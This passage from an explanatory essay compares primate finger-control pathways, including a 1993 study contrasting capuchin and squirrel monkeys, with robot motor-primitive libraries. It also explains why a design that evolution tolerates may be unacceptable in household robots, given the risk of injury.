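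The difference matters to a designer. If synergies are fixed circuits, the experiment resembles a robot whose library lacks a needed primitive. But if they are habits, it resembles a trained policy that could command the right motion but keeps producing familiar ones, like the vision-language-action models that failed when the instructions changed. In that case, more varied practice would help without any new access to the muscles.

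### How far the comparison with evolution goes

The direct pathway shows that a system can gain lower-level control without giving up its older primitives, but it is much weaker evidence that every library eventually needs such an addition. Bortoff and Strick (1993) compared two species of South American monkey in *Corticospinal Terminations in Two New-World Primates*. Capuchins, which are highly dexterous, had substantial connections from the cortex to the part of the spinal cord that contains the hand's motor neurons, while the less dexterous squirrel monkeys had very few. Many mammals manage without a well-developed direct route, presumably because independent finger control would rarely help with the tasks they face.

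Evolution also selects for survival and reproduction, whether or not an outside reviewer could predict how the animals will move. The process can continue even when individual animals are injured or killed. A company that gives a household robot raw control has to account for each injury, so a design that succeeded in primates may still be unacceptable in that robot.
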